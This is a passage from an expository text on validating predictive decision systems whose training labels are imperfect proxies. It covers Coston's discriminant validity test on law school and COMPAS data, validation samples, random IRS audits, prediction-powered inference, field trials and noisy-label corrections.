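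Their method puts the three models' predictions on a common scale and combines them in a weighted average. Suppose one patient scores 2.0 for costs and 0.5 for chronic conditions, while another scores 0.8 and 1.5. If the two predictions get equal weight, the first patient ranks higher, with 1.25 to the second's 1.15. If chronic conditions get 70% of the weight, the second ranks higher, with 1.29 to 0.95. For each patient, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest rank that any set of weights could produce. If a patient would get a place under some weights but not others, the decision depends on the choice of target.

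This was true of nearly 5% of cases. For comparison, the researchers kept a single target and tried every model that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Switching between these models changed the decision in at most a little over 1% of cases when the target was chronic conditions, and a little over 2% when it was total costs. Choosing the target therefore mattered more than choosing between good models of the same target. The 5% figure is large relative to the programme, since only 1.3% of the observations in the original study were of enrolled patients.

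When the programme had room for a tenth of patients, more than half of those selected qualified under every weighting. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call these cases stable and argue that the hospital can be more confident about them. That seems right for the choice among these three targets. But all three come from the records of one health system, so someone whom that system has overlooked could be left out under every weighting.

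The researchers also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, which were 5% for total costs and 95% for chronic conditions. The combined score still captured each outcome reasonably well, and they suggest it may offer the "best of both worlds". However, selecting more people from a disadvantaged group does not by itself show that a score measures need better. In their other experiment, the protected group consisted mostly of middle-aged people, while one target favoured the young and the other the old. An average of the two could select more of the protected group than either target alone because it favoured people in the middle. In the hospital data, the evidence that the score measures need better comes from the biomarkers.

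### Convergent and discriminant validity

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a good measure needs both convergent and discriminant validity. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with different ways of measuring the same thing, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of things it is supposed to differ from.

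Tests of convergence should compare measures whose methods are as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different methods as validity, with no sharp line between them. A match between a patient's costs this year and last year mostly shows that costs are a reliable measure. A match between costs and blood tests would be better evidence that both reflect illness.

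One of their examples shows why a single method can mislead. A 1934 study measured schoolchildren's traits with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13, and the two measures of honesty at only 0.12. The children probably gave high marks for everything to classmates they liked. A researcher with only the ratings might have concluded that polite children are honest.

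Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and setting out all the correlations in a table. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly than measures of different traits by different methods. Preferably, they should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The traits should also be related to each other in the same pattern under each method. They found that published measures rarely met all these conditions.

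A test can also fail because its scores correlate too strongly with measures of something else. In the 1930s, a psychologist studied a test of "social intelligence", with sections on remembering faces, recognising moods and sense of humour. Three of its sections correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but they generally correlated more strongly with sections of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that the test measured anything distinct.

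Predictive models can fail in the same way. Mullainathan (2021), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, describes a model built to detect disease in chest X-rays that did very well in testing. Its developers looked at which parts of the images it relied on and found that it was detecting pen marks that radiologists had made to note problems. Checking how well the scores predicted the pen marks would also have revealed this.

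Disagreement between two measures can be useful too. Campbell and Fiske suggest that both measures may be poor, that one may measure something else, or that the trait may not be a single thing. Mullainathan gives an example involving knee arthritis, which doctors grade from X-rays. The grade accounts for only about 10% of the variation in patients' pain. The racial gap in reported pain was 10.6 points, and accounting for the grade reduced it only to 9.7. The extra pain might have come from outside the knee, from causes such as stress or poor access to medication, or from something inside the knee that the grade didn't capture. A model trained to predict pain from the X-rays alone explained more of the gap than the grade did. So at least part of the explanation was visible in the knee, and a model trained to copy doctors' grades would have missed it.

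Campbell and Fiske designed their rules for people comparing correlations by eye. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the rules include no statistical tests and no correction for random measurement error. Such error can hide real agreement. If two traits have a true correlation of 0.8, but their measures have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the expected correlation between the measures is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.54.

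Marsh and colleagues solve both problems by measuring each trait with several questions, estimating the correlations without the random error, and testing the differences between them. They demonstrate the method on data from 18,047 students. Builders of decision systems usually can't do the same, because their records contain only one measure of each outcome.

### A statistical test for predictive models

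Coston offers a test of discriminant validity that needs only one version of each outcome. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not be predicting. The impermissible proxy might be race, or anxiety if the model is meant to detect depression. The analyst then checks whether the model predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

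The analyst first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome. Using cases set aside for this purpose, the analyst fits a curve that converts a score, s, into the probability of the outcome:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(As + B))

A and B are fitted to the data separately for each outcome, so the same score might become a 60% chance of above-average grades and a 95% chance of being White. This step matters because a model's raw scores can contain a great deal of information about race even if they look nothing like probabilities of belonging to a racial group.

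The analyst calculates a loss for each person and each outcome on a new set of cases. One option is the log loss, −ln(q), where q is the probability that the recalibrated score assigned to what happened. If the score gave a student a 60% chance of above-average grades and the student got them, the loss is 0.51. If it gave a 95% chance that the same student is White, and the student is White, the loss is 0.05, so the score predicted this student's race better than their grades.

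With one permissible proxy, the analyst subtracts its loss from the impermissible proxy's loss and uses a standard test to check whether the differences tend to be positive. With several permissible proxies, the analyst ranks the losses for each person and finds the impermissible proxy's average rank. The analyst then shuffles the outcome labels many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average rank that high.

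The model passes only if the result is statistically significant, typically at the 5% level, with a stricter threshold when the analyst runs several tests. A model that actually predicts the impermissible proxy at least as well as the permissible ones should therefore seldom pass.

### Law school grades and race

Coston tried the test on data about American law students. The model used applicants' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible proxies were gender and race, recorded only as White or non-White.

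| Outcome | AUC of the model's scores |
|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Final grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of students, it predicted race better than it predicted any of the three measures of success. Coston also tried a model trained to hide information about race. That model's AUC for race was only 0.64, about the same as its AUC for the bar exam, but it did not pass either.

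The AUC of 0.89 is the more convincing part of this result. Coston recalibrates the scores partly to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from affecting the comparison, but this doesn't seem to work completely. About 93% of the students were White, so an uninformative score would give every student a 93% chance of being White, and its loss would be 0.07 for each White student. About half the students had grades above the median, so an uninformative score for grades would have a loss of 0.69. The model could therefore appear to predict race better than grades for most students without containing any information about race.

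One of Coston's additional results points to the same problem. The model's AUC was 0.54 for high family income, barely better than chance, and 0.65 for final grades. But after recalibration, its loss was lower for income than for final grades in 92% of cases. Only about 8% of applicants were in the high-income category, so we would expect 92% from a score that gave everyone a low chance of high income.

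The same weakness can let a bad model pass. Suppose 5% of benefit claims are fraudulent and half the claimants are women. A score that predicted the claimant's sex correctly 80% of the time but had no information about fraud would have an average loss of about 0.50 for sex and 0.20 for fraud, so it would easily pass the test. Analysts could reduce this problem by comparing how much the score improves on a constant guess for each outcome. Here the improvement would be 28% for sex and zero for fraud. Comparing AUCs would also reveal the problem.

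### COMPAS, age and race

Coston's other example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. Courts usually see the scores grouped into low, medium and high risk. The formula is secret, but researchers have long studied a dataset from Broward County, Florida, that lists each defendant's score, age, race and later arrests. Earlier research found that simple models using only age and past offences predict new arrests about as well as more complex ones, which raises the question of whether such scores do much more than identify young defendants.

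The permissible proxy was a new arrest within two years, which Coston uses only for illustration because arrests are a disputed measure of reoffending. The impermissible proxies were being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for a new arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black.

COMPAS did not pass for either age or race. It missed by a wide margin for age, but that result has the same weakness as the law-school result, because defendants under 25 were a minority. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the threshold of 0.025. An appendix to the paper lists the same comparison as a pass, so the race result is weak evidence either way.

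Coston warns against treating a failure to pass as proof that a model is invalid. The test limits how often flawed models pass but doesn't control how often sound ones fail. Suppose analysts test 100 flawed models and 100 sound ones on small datasets, and 95 of the flawed models and 60 of the sound ones fail. Sound models would then account for 60 of the 155 failures (39%). Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the model still fails, reconsidering the target before adjusting the model.

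A sound model may also predict an impermissible proxy well because the proxy is related to the target. If young people commit more crimes, an accurate forecast of crime will tend to give them higher scores. Coston's test allows for this by requiring only that the model predict the permissible proxy better than the impermissible one. But when the target is hard to predict and age is easy to predict, even the best possible model might fail the test.

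COMPAS would have passed that comparison if the p-value for race had been slightly lower, but its scores would still have been forecasts of arrest. The test also covers only the impermissible proxies that someone thought to include. Campbell and Fiske similarly argued that researchers can show that a psychological measure differs from two or three other traits, but never from all of them.

### Proxies that share a bias

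Agreement between proxies is most misleading when they share a bias. Suppose two proxies are each the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the target (variance 1), a bias common to both proxies (variance 2), and random noise that is separate for each proxy (variance 1). The proxies have a correlation of 0.75 with each other, but each has a correlation of only 0.5 with the target. Without the shared bias, their correlation with each other would fall to 0.5, while each proxy's correlation with the target would rise to 0.71.

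An analyst who chose the proxies that agreed best would therefore choose the worse pair. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the two columns of data alone, because agreement caused by a shared bias looks the same as agreement caused by the target. Telling them apart requires knowing how each outcome gets into the records.

Child welfare records are a difficult case, because staff in the same system confirm allegations, offer services and recommend removing children from their homes. Hospital admissions for injuries would be a more independent check, since different people record them for a different purpose. They would still miss neglect that causes no injury, and a doctor suspicious of poor parents might be quicker to admit their children.

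There are fewer independent outcomes to compare with the DWP fraud model's scores, because investigators' findings and refused payments both depend on staff judging a claimant's evidence.

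## Observing the target directly on a sample of cases

If all the recorded outcomes may share a bias, an organisation can pick a random set of cases, called a validation sample, measure the target in each as carefully as its budget allows, and compare the results with the proxy. For example, a benefits agency might ask its best investigators to interview a few hundred claimants and judge whether each one meant to deceive the agency. Interviewing every claimant would cost too much, but a few hundred interviews are enough for a rough estimate of how often the proxy is wrong.

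The sample has to include cases that the system did not flag. Suppose a system flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims and investigators confirm fraud in 300 of them. If the other 9,000 claims contain 30 frauds, the system caught 91% of all fraud. If they contain 900, it caught 25%. Nobody can tell which is true by looking only at flagged claims. (DWP does review some low-scoring requests for advances, but its staff judge them by the same imperfect standard as the rest.)

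### How many cases to review

Suppose reviewers examine 400 random cases and disagree with the proxy in 80, or 20%. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would typically vary from one random sample to another, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

The standard error is two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the proxy's error rate is probably between 16% and 24%. Halving the width of the interval would take 1,600 cases.

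The same 400 cases also give the prediction model's true error rate. Suppose the model differs from the proxy in 40 of them, and the proxy is wrong in eight of those 40. The model is right in those eight and wrong in the remaining 32. It is also wrong in the other 72 cases where the proxy is wrong, which makes 104 errors, or 26%. The two disagreement rates alone, 10% and 20%, would allow any true error rate from 10% to 30%. The reviews narrow this to about 22% to 30%.

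Estimates for small groups are much less precise. A group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute about 20 of the 400 cases, and an error rate of 20% in those cases would have an interval from roughly 2% to 38%. An agency that wanted a standard error of two points for each of five groups would need 400 cases from each, or 2,000 in all. Even then, a standard test would miss a five-point difference between two groups in the proxy's error rate more than half the time.

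Rare outcomes cause the same difficulty. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, 400 random claims will include about 20 frauds. If the proxy misses eight of them, the estimate of b is 40%, with an interval from about 19% to 61%. Reviewers can find more frauds by sampling more of the suspicious claims, but they then have to weight the results. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) recommends this design for estimating how common a rare disease is.

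Suppose 1,000 claims have high scores and 9,000 have low scores, and reviewers examine 200 of each. They find 60 frauds among the high scores and four among the low scores. Each reviewed claim represents five claims in the high-scoring group and 45 in the low-scoring group, so the estimated total is 300 + 180 = 480 frauds, or 4.8% of all claims. Dividing 64 frauds by 400 reviews would wrongly give 16%. The weighted estimate is imprecise because 180 of the 480 estimated frauds are extrapolated from four cases.

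### Blood tests and doctors' diagnoses

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey provides both a common proxy for diabetes and a much better measure for the same people. Staff ask participants whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with diabetes, and also test their blood. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used the survey's data from 2011 to 2018 on 18,000 adults. They trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index. They then compared its scores with a better label, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a diagnosis or a blood test indicating diabetes.

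The scores underestimated risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A model with the same inputs but trained on the better label did not systematically underestimate any group's risk, so the proxy label caused the problem. These underestimates could affect people's care. The researchers assume that doctors should screen anyone with a risk above 1.5%, so a patient with a true risk of 2% and a score of 1% would not get the screening they should.

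The researchers' better label counted everyone with a diagnosis as diabetic, so the proxy could err only by missing cases. Scores based on the proxy were therefore bound to be too low overall. The difference between groups did not follow from this definition and is the more important finding.

The survey's tests did not depend on a doctor ordering them, unlike the blood tests that Obermeyer and colleagues used to study the Optum score. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to health care explains some of the difference between groups, but their comparison doesn't test that explanation.

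### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly audits tax returns that look suspicious, so it doesn't learn how much tax other people underreport. It also audits a small random sample for research, in which examiners check nearly every line. (Some kinds of taxpayer have a higher chance of selection, and analysts weight the results to allow for this.)

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these research audits to study whom the IRS audits and why. The IRS does not collect data on race, but the researchers estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low- and middle-income workers.

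Public documents describe the main programme for auditing these claimants as a search for people who claim credits they don't qualify for. The IRS could instead look for the largest amounts of underreported tax from any source. The random audits had measured both, so the researchers could simulate each policy while keeping the share of claimants audited at its actual 1.45%. They tested each target using the examiners' findings as a perfect forecast, and also using a trained model's predictions.

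| Target and method | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All underreported tax, perfect forecast | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| All underreported tax, model | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect forecast | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Overclaimed credits, model | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

The actual audit rates were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, close to the rates under the model that predicted overclaimed credits. Changing the target reversed the disparity, but even with a perfect forecast of overclaimed credits, Black claimants would have been audited at nearly twice the rate of others.

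The two targets capture different errors. Large overclaims of credits usually involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim, an error that was more common on Black taxpayers' returns. The largest amounts of underreported tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and those people were disproportionately non-Black.

The IRS had a practical reason to prefer the narrower target. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the extra underreporting found would far exceed the extra cost, but an agency with few trained examiners might have to do fewer audits.

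The study also needed a validation sample for one of its own proxies. The researchers estimated each taxpayer's race from their name and neighbourhood, then checked the method against the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers had given on North Carolina voter records. The range of 2.9 to 4.7 is wide because some uncertainty about race remained.

The simulations are strong evidence that the choice of target affects whom the IRS audits. They are weaker evidence about the agency's own model because its details are secret, but the close match in audit rates suggests that the researchers approximated it closely. According to the non-profit CSSP, the IRS commissioner confirmed the disparity and promised changes.

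### Adding cheap labels to a trusted sample

Experts' time limits the size of a validation sample, but cheap labels can cover every case. A cheap label could be the proxy already in the records, or the answer of a language model that has processed the case file. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two kinds of label:

estimate = average cheap label in a large group + average of (trusted label − cheap label) in the reviewed sample

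Suppose experts review 400 random claims and find fraud in 88, or 22%. A language model marks 104 of the same claims (26%) as fraudulent, and marks 24% of another 10,000 that nobody has reviewed. The model's rate was four points too high in the sample, so subtracting four points from 24% gives an estimate of 20%. This is lower than the experts' 22% because the model marked a larger share of the 400 claims than of the 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly more fraud than usual.

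*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the cheap labels can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the second part of the formula removes the bias. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) notes that survey statisticians already knew this formula as the "difference estimator". A later version multiplies the cheap labels by a weight that is close to zero when the labels are uninformative.

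The more closely the proxy labels follow the trusted ones, the fewer trusted labels are needed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that if the correlation between them is ρ and proxy labels are plentiful, the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². A correlation of 0.7 therefore reduces the number by about half.

Even an accurate labeller can save far fewer expert reviews when the outcome is rare. Suppose a language model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly marks 10% of honest claims. If 20% of claims are fraudulent, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a saving of 43%, so about 230 expert reviews would give as precise an estimate as 400 without the model. If 5% are fraudulent, the saving is only 20%. The calculation also needs to be done separately for each group, because a language model that does worse on one group's files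 will save fewer reviews there, and a single correction for everyone could hide opposite errors in two groups.

### What the combined estimate assumes

Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the basic method. The reviewed and unreviewed cases must come from the same population, with the reviewed cases chosen at random. The labeling model must not have been trained on either set. Every case must have all the model's inputs.

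They tested the first two on data about house prices, where they knew the right answers. When they used the same trusted labels both to train a model and to correct it, some intervals that should have contained the right answer 90% of the time did so only about half the time. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) avoids this error by dividing the trusted labels between training and correction.

In the other test, Song and colleagues made expensive houses up to ten times as likely to have a trusted label. Every method gave biased estimates, including the ordinary one that used only the trusted labels. An agency that treated its past investigations as a trusted sample would risk the same bias, since investigators chose those cases because they looked suspicious.

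Choosing some cases more often than others need not bias the estimate if the analysts set each case's chance of selection. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that sets the chance of human review as each case arrives. The chance is higher for cases where people's labels are hard to predict from language models' outputs, but it never falls to zero. Each reviewed case is weighted by the inverse of its chance of review, so a case with a 10% chance counts ten times.

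Unlike ordinary intervals, theirs also stay valid if analysts check them repeatedly and stop collecting labels as soon as the intervals are narrow enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

Gao and colleagues assume that cases are independent draws from a population that doesn't change, and that the chance of review depends only on information available beforehand. The first assumption would fail if fraudsters changed their methods during the study. Gao and colleagues do not assume that the language models are accurate, unbiased or independent of one another. However, the method estimates the average human label, so if the reviewers share a bias, the estimate will have the same bias, even if it is precise.

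Model-generated labels may help less in practice than in theory. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) cites evidence that the gains are often small or negligible. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested labels from 18 language models on 37 tasks from published social science. Without correction, even the best models' labels led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. Corrections related to prediction-powered inference reduced false findings to the expected rate, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

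Current models are stronger, so the 31% is probably out of date. The trade-off will probably last longer, because a correction based on a few human labels is itself uncertain. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to check 5–10% of the texts, but the number of checks usually matters more than the percentage. Five per cent of 1,000 texts is 50, which would leave a standard error of nearly six percentage points on an error rate of 20%.

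### When the better measure is wrong or impossible

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they disagree with the proxy in 20% of cases and are themselves wrong in 5%, the proxy's true error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 25%, before allowing for sampling error. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that random tax audits also miss some underreporting. They expect this to matter little for their results because the known inaccuracies are concentrated among people with the highest incomes.

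When two experts judge each case separately, the rate at which they disagree gives a minimum for their average error rate. If they give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so experts who disagree in 15% of cases have error rates that average at least 7.5%. The true average could be much higher, because both may give the same wrong answer in other cases.

This reasoning assumes that each case has a right answer. Two social workers with the same facts about a child may disagree because they define neglect differently. Further investigation won't settle their disagreement, though a clearer definition might. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) studies selective college admissions, where there is no agreed right answer to check decisions against, so it measures how much an algorithm's output changes the decisions rather than whether they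 were correct.

Some targets have a true value that nobody can observe. An investigator can question a claimant for hours and still only infer what the person intended. Once a county has investigated a family, nobody can see what would have happened without the investigation. The county could estimate the average outcome without investigation by leaving a random group of calls uninvestigated, but some of the children those calls concern might be in danger.

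Reviews also burden people whom nobody suspects. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and an investigation for child abuse is far more intrusive. An agency may therefore have good reason to review fewer cases than its statisticians want.

### Trials of the decisions

A validation sample can show how well a score matches the target, but not whether people make better decisions when they see the score. An organisation can test that with a field trial, in which it shows staff the score in a random selection of cases and compares the outcomes with those in the remaining cases.

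*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial, with a sample size of 4,681, in which workers used an algorithm to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions related to maltreatment, and admissions for child injuries fell by 29%. This is better evidence of benefit than any accuracy figure, because hospital admissions are close to the harm the workers were trying to prevent and the data came from hospitals. Hospital records do miss some neglect, however.

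*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later referrals for maltreatment. That outcome is harder to interpret, because repeat referrals are a poor guide to abuse. Later versions of Allegheny County's tool do not predict repeat referrals, according to the county human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). In Northampton, the extra foster placements might also have reduced reports about the children's homes even if the children were no better off.

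Random assignment makes the two groups of families similar at the start, but it can't ensure that the county measures harm equally accurately in both. Suppose 10% of children come to harm in each group, so the score has no effect. In the group without scores, the county learns of half the cases and records a rate of 5%. In the other group, families receive more services, and the extra visits let the county learn of 70% of the cases and record a rate of 7%. The trial would wrongly suggest that the score had hurt children.

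Missing outcomes can also remain a problem. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a trial in Utah that randomly assigned whether judges received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for deciding whom to release before trial. The trial did not randomly assign release, so detained defendants still had no recorded outcome. The researchers had to assume they knew everything relevant that had influenced the judges. This assumption was more plausible than usual because the researchers had all the information available to the judges at the time.

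A trial that finds no benefit doesn't show whether the target was wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that, in an earlier trial, giving judges the same tool had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' behaviour. Liu and colleagues describe another trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool's recommendations of programmes for jobseekers. Even a perfect measure of the target could not have helped much in either case. A six-year trial of advising based on student data at Georgia State University raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. The university wanted to improve graduation and could measure it from its own records.

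If the records are less reliable, the organisers of a trial can collect a validation sample of its outcomes. Reviewers who don't know which cases involved the score assess a random selection from each group. This can take many reviews, because with 400 cases per group they could easily miss a fall in the rate of harm from 10% to 7%.

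## Estimating the target from error rates or several noisy indicators

Suppose a validation sample has shown a benefits agency that its reviewers mark 10% of honest claims as inaccurate (a = 0.1) and miss 30% of frauds (b = 0.3). The agency can use these two numbers to correct its estimates for all the claims that nobody rechecked. If the error rates are the same for every kind of claim, the equation that links recorded and true rates also holds for each kind separately. With r(x) for the recorded risk of claims with features x, and p(x) for their true risk of fraud:

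r(x) = a + (1 − a − b) p(x)

In this example, r(x) = 0.1 + 0.6 p(x), so a claim with a 40% chance of being recorded as fraudulent has a 50% chance of actually being fraudulent. An agency whose model is calibrated against the recorded labels can convert its scores this way without retraining the model.

### Correcting the training

Builders can also put the correction into the training itself, as Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Training a model means reducing its average loss, or penalty. Let ℓ₁ be the penalty that a score would get if the right answer were 1, and ℓ₀ the penalty if it were 0. The corrected penalties are:

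recorded label 1: [(1 − a)ℓ₁ − bℓ₀] / (1 − a − b)

recorded label 0: [(1 − b)ℓ₀ − aℓ₁] / (1 − a − b)

If a claim has a score of 0.8 and the penalty is the squared gap between score and label, ℓ₁ is 0.04 and ℓ₀ is 0.64. With the agency's error rates, the corrected penalties are −0.26 for a recorded 1 (a negative penalty is a reward) and 0.74 for a recorded 0. Reviewers record a 1 for 70% of fraudulent claims, so the average penalty for a fraudulent claim with this score is 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04. They record a 1 for 10% of honest claims, so the average for an honest claim is 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64. Both averages match the penalties that correct labels would have given, so the label errors cancel out over many claims.

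The correction increases random variation. The ordinary penalties for this score differ by 0.6 and the corrected ones by 1.0, but the corrected difference would be 6 if a and b were both 0.45. Natarajan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the corrected training produces nearly the best model of the chosen type, but the amount of data needed grows as a + b approaches 1. With too little data, a flexible model may fit individual mislabelled cases because doing so earns large rewards.

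The best-known experimental result in the paper is weaker evidence for the correction than it looks. With 40% of the labels flipped in a small artificial data set, the method still predicted 88.5% of the correct labels, compared with 90.8% when none were flipped. But the flips were equally common in both directions, which makes the method identical to an ordinary one with no correction. The result shows how little harm evenly spread random errors do to yes-or-no predictions.

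### When the assumed error rates are wrong

Builders can't reliably find a and b by trying several values and keeping the ones that best predict held-out labels, because those labels contain the same errors. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues tuned their corrections this way in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018). In some tests they flipped 30% of the positive labels and 10% of the negative ones, which should have made a correction necessary. With one common type of linear model, the tuned and uncorrected versions had identical accuracy on all seven data sets, which suggests that the tuning had chosen no correction. With another type, tuning helped on three of the seven.

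The same paper finds that accuracy usually changes little when the assumed rates are wrong by up to 0.4. However, the true error rates in that test were equal, and accuracy measures only whether each yes-or-no prediction is right. An estimate of the amount of fraud depends much more on the assumed rates, especially when fraud is rare. Suppose reviewers mark 5% of claims as inaccurate and miss 20% of frauds.

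| Assumed share of honest claims marked inaccurate (a) | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 1.3% |
| 6% | −1.4% |

The estimate can therefore fall by about two-thirds if a is off by two percentage points. Errors in b matter less here. With a at 2%, doubling b from 20% to 40% raises the estimate only from 3.8% to 5.2%.

The last row is impossible, so the recorded data rule out some error rates. If reviewers had marked 6% of honest claims inaccurate, they would have marked at least 6% of all claims inaccurate, unless they marked fraudulent claims less often than honest ones.

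### Anchors

The same reasoning gives tighter limits when recorded risk varies between kinds of claim. Suppose a model estimates the recorded risk at 10% for the safest kind of claim and 70% for the riskiest. If the error rates are constant, a can't be more than 0.1 and b can't be more than 0.3.

An anchor assumption turns such a limit into an estimate. If the safest kind of claim is never fraudulent, every positive label among those claims is wrong, so a is exactly 0.1. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) estimates both error rates from the lowest predicted probability of each label. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need for error rates as the bottleneck for such corrections, since builders who don't know these rates need correct labels, repeated labels or further assumptions.

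In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan and colleagues set out three anchors that builders can combine.

| Anchor | Assumption | What it gives in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | The safest kind of claim (10% recorded risk) is never fraudulent | a = 0.1 |
| Maximum | The riskiest kind (70% recorded risk) is always fraudulent | b = 0.3 |
| Base rate | Other research shows that 30% of all claims are fraudulent, while reviewers mark 28% as inaccurate | a + 0.3(1 − a − b) = 0.28 |

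Recorded risk rises linearly with true risk, so any two of these anchors determine the line and give both error rates. A base rate is often the easiest anchor to defend, because researchers regularly estimate how common something is without identifying every case, as they have for undiagnosed heart attacks.

The maximum anchor is riskier. Suppose the riskiest kind of claim has only an 85% chance of being fraudulent. Its recorded risk would then be 61%. A builder who assumed that all these claims were fraudulent would estimate b as 0.39 instead of 0.3, and could not detect the mistake from the labels.

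### Error rates that depend on the decision

A proxy's errors can also depend on the organisation's decision. A patient outside a care programme might have a heart attack that no doctor diagnoses. Inside the programme, the same patient might avoid the heart attack but be wrongly diagnosed with one, because doctors are watching more closely. Guerdan and colleagues therefore allow a and b to depend on the decision.

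Their main evidence that this matters is the gap in error rates between enrolled and unenrolled patients in the public synthetic version of the health-cost data. They counted patients above the 55th percentile for costs as high-cost, and those above the 55th percentile for chronic conditions as high-need.

| Patients | Number | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
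| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The error rates for all patients are almost the same as those for unenrolled patients, who make up 99% of the total. Applying the overall rates to enrolled patients would give badly wrong estimates. For an enrolled patient with an 80% recorded chance of high costs, the overall rates would give an impossible 172% chance of high need, while the rates for enrolled patients would give 70%.

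The gap between the groups is too large to be due to chance. Even if only 100 of the enrolled patients were below the cut-off for need, the standard error of the 0.64 would be about five percentage points, and the gap is 27. When the researchers generated a new synthetic version of the data, they got 0.65 and 0.14 for the enrolled. It is less clear whether the programme caused the gap, because the hospital chose patients partly by their predicted costs. The patients it enrolled might have cost more than equally ill patients anyway. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that enrolment was not random.

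Their method combines the corrected loss with the approach to hypothetical outcomes that Coston, Mishler and colleagues used for the child-abuse hotline. Suppose a county wants to predict what would happen without an investigation. Its analysts divide past cases into three parts. They use the first to estimate a and b among uninvestigated cases from a pair of anchors, and the second to train a model that predicts which cases go uninvestigated. They then train the final model on the uninvestigated cases in the third part, using the corrected loss and giving extra weight to the kinds of case that workers usually investigate. If half of all cases went uninvestigated but only 10% of a certain kind did, each uninvestigated case of that kind counts five times.

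Like the earlier approach, the method requires consistency, exchangeability and positivity, but exchangeability must now hold for the target as well as the proxy. Error rates must also be constant among cases with the same decision.

Guerdan and colleagues tested it on simulated cases for which they knew the true outcome without treatment. The table shows the percentage of these outcomes that each model predicted correctly for four pairs of error rates, after training on up to 60,000 cases.

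| Training | a = 0, b = 0.4 | a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | a = 0.4, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 46.8 |
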